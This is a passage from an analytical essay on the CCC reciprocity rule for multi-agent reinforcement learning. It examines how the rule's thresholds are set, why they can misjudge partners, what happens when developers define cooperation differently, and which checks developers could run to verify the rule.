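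In all these experiments, people knew how much money was at stake and what each choice could pay. Green and Porter's firms likewise know the demand for their product and their rivals' costs. Neither the people nor the firms have to estimate the value of cooperation by training neural networks and simulating games, so this evidence does not show how often a learned estimate would lead an agent to punish an honest partner.

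## How simple the rule is to explain, inspect and verify

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe CCC as "simple to understand" and add that it requires only information about payoff rates, not about the policies that produce them. Both claims are fair when CCC is compared with amTFT. CCC is simpler in some ways than in others. It is short to state and takes little computation to run, but a partner can only partly predict its behavior, and most of what an outsider would want to check is in the trained networks.

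### Stating and running the rule

The rule can be stated in one sentence, but a programmer also needs to know what the agent does when its total exactly equals the threshold. It defects under Peysakhovich and Lerer's written definition but cooperates in their pseudocode. This matters at the start of a game of Pong, when the total and the threshold are both 0.

The pseudocode also advances the simulated games by one step before it compares the totals so, read literally, it compares the agent's total so far with a threshold for one step later. This matters little in Fishery, where a cooperator earns only about 0.14 per step. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1) and a slack (α) of 0.05, an agent would have 0 before round one and need 2.85 to cooperate, so it would defect. Two such agents would earn 1 each, then need 5.7, and would never cooperate. A reader can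 spot this mismatch in a few lines of code and fix it by comparing totals for the same number of steps.

The rule takes little computation during play, since nearly all of it is done beforehand. Training took 40,000 games in Fishery, 38,000 in Pong and 100,000 in Coins, while setting a threshold takes 64 games. An amTFT agent needs the same kind of training, so CCC saves only on simulation during play.

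### Predicting the agent's next move

A partner can predict tit-for-tat's next move by remembering only their own last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who knows α can predict a CCC agent almost as easily by keeping track of its total payoff. In Fishery, the partner knows neither the agent's total payoff nor its threshold.

A neighbour who has always cooperated can expect cooperation in return, but can't be sure of it. If fish arrive independently, the agent's total after 1,000 steps averages 141, with a standard deviation of about 21. The threshold under the Fishery settings is near 111, so the agent would be defecting at the end of about 7% of such games. The neighbour would notice only that its own catch had fallen, which could also be due to bad luck.

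An agent could make itself more predictable by announcing when it is retaliating, as Clifton and Riché's agents can. An agent that receives the announcement does not punish in return, and it stops updating its model of the partner until the punishment ends.

The same idea would help two CCC agents. In the earlier example, A defected by accident in round five and both players ended up defecting forever. Suppose B had announced its retaliation in rounds six and seven, and A had left those rounds out of both its total and its threshold. A would have kept cooperating, and B would have had 22 after round seven, more than the 19.95 it needed, so both would have cooperated from round eight on. However, a cheat could avoid retaliation by announcing a punishment whenever it wanted to defect.

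### What is written by hand and what is learned

| Written by hand | Learned or simulated |
|---|---|
| The running total of the agent's rewards | The agent's cooperative policy |
| The comparison with the threshold | The agent's defecting policy |
| The slack (α) and the percentile (q) | The partner's cooperative policy |
| The number of simulated games of each kind (k) | The partner's defecting policy |
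| The definition of cooperation as the highest summed reward | The threshold curve |

The items on the left take up a few lines of code, but what that code does depends on the items on the right, which come from neural networks and a simulator. CCC's comparison uses only payoff rates, but those rates come from the policies. A developer could avoid relying on the policies by measuring the rates in real games between cooperators, if records of such games existed and someone could confirm that the players were cooperating.

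The threshold does not depend on the agent's own defecting policy, because the simulated games pair the agent's cooperative policy with each of the partner's two policies. If the agent's defecting policy were bad at depriving a defector of its gains, the threshold curve would still look normal. The fault would show up only in games against a defector, who would earn more than it should.

CCC also has access to its partner's rewards before play begins, though not during play. Clifton and Riché, whose agents likewise maximise a joint reward, say that perhaps their most restrictive assumption is that each player knows the other's reward function. A player might gain by misreporting its own reward function.

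A false report could let a neighbour exploit a CCC agent in Fishery. Suppose the neighbour's developer claims that a young fish is worth 4 to the neighbour, when it is really worth 1. The summed reward then appears highest if the neighbour eats every young fish on its own shore while the agent still lets its young fish swim across. The agent catches almost nothing in simulated games between players who cooperate in this way, so its threshold is very low. In the real game, it keeps cooperating with a neighbour who takes everything.

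### Two agents, one rule, different verdicts

Honest developers can also end up with different thresholds. Suppose two of them train CCC agents for Fishery separately, using identical code with q at 0.1 and α at 0.05. In agent B's training, the simulated partner happened to become better at keeping out of the way of the fish. Each agent then plays a game with the same unfamiliar neighbour, and each has a total of 100 after 400 steps. The figures are invented:

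| At step 400 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Low percentile of the cooperative totals | 96 | 108 |
| Average total against a defector | 24 | 26 |
| Threshold | 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 24 = 92.4 | 0.95 × 108 + 0.05 × 26 = 103.9 |
| Real total | 100 | 100 |
| What the agent does | Cooperates | Defects |

Both agents have applied the rule correctly. B has raised a false alarm if the neighbour left every young fish alone but sometimes blocked their path, and A has missed a defection if the neighbour secretly took one young fish in ten. Someone would have to look at what the neighbour did to find out which agent judged it correctly. Comparing the agents' programs would not help, because they are the same.

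*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) describes the same problem in a noisy version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both lose badly if neither does. Each agent has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Both use the same rule, which is to play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff according to their own estimate. The errors determine which player each agent expects to back down, and a quarter of the time neither does.

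Clifton proposes that the agents first report their estimates to each other, average them, and act on the result. To discourage lying, an agent refuses if the two reports are too far apart. CCC agents could similarly exchange threshold curves before a game. But each would gain by persuading its partner to accept a lower threshold. Only the risk of refusal keeps the agents honest, so some attempts at agreement would have to fail.

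### When developers define cooperation differently

More accurate estimates would not help if the developers had different outcomes in mind. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that people care about inequality and social norms as well as the total reward. In unequal games these considerations can conflict.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give a small example. Two players each choose B or S, and both get 0 if their choices differ. Otherwise the payoffs are:

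| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow a shared coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A developer who wants the highest sum will choose B. One who cares most about the worse-off player will choose S, and one who multiplies the payoffs will choose the coin toss. All three principles treat the two players impartially.

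This game shows what would happen to CCC's thresholds, although it is not a social dilemma, since nobody gains by choosing differently from the other player. Suppose player 1's developer maximises the sum and player 2's developer protects the worse-off player. With α at 0.05 and the payoff of being exploited taken as 0, player 1 needs an average payoff above 3.8 and player 2 needs one above 1.9. No mixture of B and S gives both players enough, so at least one will always regard the other as a defector. Both thresholds can be met only when α exceeds 0.25, which would leave both agents open to much more cheating.

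Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with amTFT in an unequal version of Coins. Some coins pay out only if both agents step on them together. Always collecting these gives the highest sum, but it favours one player. The result is more equal if the other player may sometimes take a coin of its own. The researchers trained some agents to maximise the sum and others to maximise the sum minus a penalty for inequality. They also built flexible agents that accept either goal. In the table, 1 is the best possible outcome by at least one of the two standards, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate:

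| | Player 2 maximises the sum | Player 2 penalises inequality | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 maximises the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1 penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 is low because the agents treated some of each other's moves as defection and punished them, even though those moves served an impartial goal. When the players swapped goals, the score was 0.92, probably because each player then favoured the outcome that was better for its partner.

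A flexible agent first checks whether its partner is pursuing the other acceptable goal. If so, it picks a goal at random again, and it punishes only behaviour that fits neither goal. This prevented most of the conflict, but a partner who accepts only one goal can get that goal every time. A CCC agent could not make the same check from its own rewards, because a cheat and a partner with a different idea of fairness may leave it with the same total. It could instead keep a threshold for each goal and apply the lowest. In the game of B and S, this would lower player 1's threshold from 3.8 to 1.9.

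Even the goal written in the code doesn't reliably show what an agent has learned. In the game of B and S, some agents that Stastny and colleagues trained to maximise the sum learned to choose S, and the researchers discarded those runs. A CCC developer who didn't notice this would set player 1's threshold at 1.9, when the stated goal implies 3.8.

Maximising the sum can also produce unequal results when the players start out equal. Morri and colleagues found that QMIX, which trains agents on their combined reward, achieved a high total in CleanUp-Lite, the river-cleaning game, but divided it very unequally. If training gave a CCC agent the unrewarded role of full-time cleaner, its cooperative payoff estimate would be about 0, and it could not tell from its own total reward whether its partner was cooperating.

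Equal payoffs are also an unreliable test of fair play. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) points out that agents with different abilities, resources or rewards can get unequal results even when they behave identically. Further training can't resolve the choice of goal either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes choosing between two standard ways of dividing the gains as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". These methods also depend on what each player would get if cooperation failed, which designers usually leave implicit.

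### What the code can show and what needs a test

An inspector with the code and a record of a game can confirm that a CCC agent followed its rule. Finding out whether the rule had the right inputs takes more work:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent add up its rewards correctly? | Read the code and a log of the rewards |
| Did it change policy exactly when its total crossed the threshold? | Read the code and a log of the totals |
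| Does the threshold follow from the stated settings and policies? | Repeat the simulations |
| Does the cooperative policy really cooperate? | Watch games with the whole lake in view |
| Does the defecting policy stop a defector from profiting? | Train a selfish learner against it |
| Would another training run give a similar threshold? | Train again |
| Does the simulator match the real game? | Take measurements in the real game |

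The threshold matches what cooperation now yields only if the cooperative policy really cooperates, the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run, and the simulator matches the real game. The estimate also has to be fairly precise, because in a long game with α at 0.05, overestimating the cooperative payoff by little more than 5% is enough to disrupt cooperation.

### Checks a developer could carry out

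The following checks are proposals, although researchers have already done parts of them.

1. **Publish the threshold curve, with α, q and k.** Peysakhovich and Lerer plot an example for Fishery alongside sample totals, so a reader can see how much room the threshold leaves for bad luck. A developer could publish the curve for every agent.
2. **Report how much the curve varies between training runs.** With 50 trained pairs, as in Fishery, this would take 3,200 simulated games. Some of them should pair policies from different runs. Stastny and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for amTFT and found that separately trained agents with the same goal did slightly worse together in unequal games than agents trained together.
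3. **Measure false alarms and missed defections against known partners.** These should include clumsy cooperators and neighbours who take only some of the young fish, as well as pure cooperators and pure defectors.
4. **Log every switch, with the step, the total and the threshold.** In a simulator, the developer can also record what the neighbour was doing on the hidden side of the lake, and so label each switch as justified or not.

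The third check needs many games. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran 22 matchups against known cooperators and defectors. If each matchup was a single game and the agent made no mistakes, then at 95% confidence its true error rate could still be as high as 13%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 games without a mistake.

Some of these tests should also vary the settings, as Clifton and Riché did for their own agents. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got −1 per step for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A cautious agent punished only if about 95% of its comparisons pointed to defection, while a sensitive one needed only 55%. Over 4,000 steps, two cautious agents averaged −1.11 each, and two sensitive agents did somewhat worse, averaging −1.28 and −1.20. But an exploiter designed to evade the cautious test got −0.98 against a cautious agent and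 −1.81 against a sensitive one. A similar table for several values of q and α would show CCC developers how much each setting lowers payoffs between cooperators and how well it limits exploitation.

### The case for a single measurable quantity

A defender of CCC can reply that every rule for a complex game will depend on something learned, and that CCC at least puts the decision to retaliate in one visible place. If an agent learns reciprocity end to end, as in the method by Foerster and colleagues, its reasons for retaliating are spread across the weights of a network, whereas a CCC agent always retaliates for the same reason, that its total was below a known number. Morri and colleagues, who also set their switching rule by hand, suggest that future agents could learn when to switch. These agents might switch at better moments, but an inspector could no longer check the decision with simple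 arithmetic.

CCC's threshold is also easy to repair. If tests show that agent B often defects on honest but clumsy neighbours, its developer can simulate 64 games with partners from other training runs and replace the curve without changing the policies.

This is a good answer to the worry that nobody can tell why a CCC agent switched, and largely answers the worry about a badly estimated threshold, provided the developer has trustworthy partners to test against. It doesn't help with disagreements about what counts as cooperation, and it gives little information about how an agent behaves after switching. In CleanUp-Lite, Morri and colleagues' agents tried to zap each other about 11,000 times during training when both always cooperated. An agent that could switch to defection made about 60,000 attempts when paired with a selfish partner. The researchers wrote the switch by hand, but the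 agent learned to defect by zapping.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a faulty cooperative policy. If a Fishery agent's "cooperative" training has taught it to eat young fish, it will eat them whether its total is above or below the threshold, and the developer will have to retrain it.
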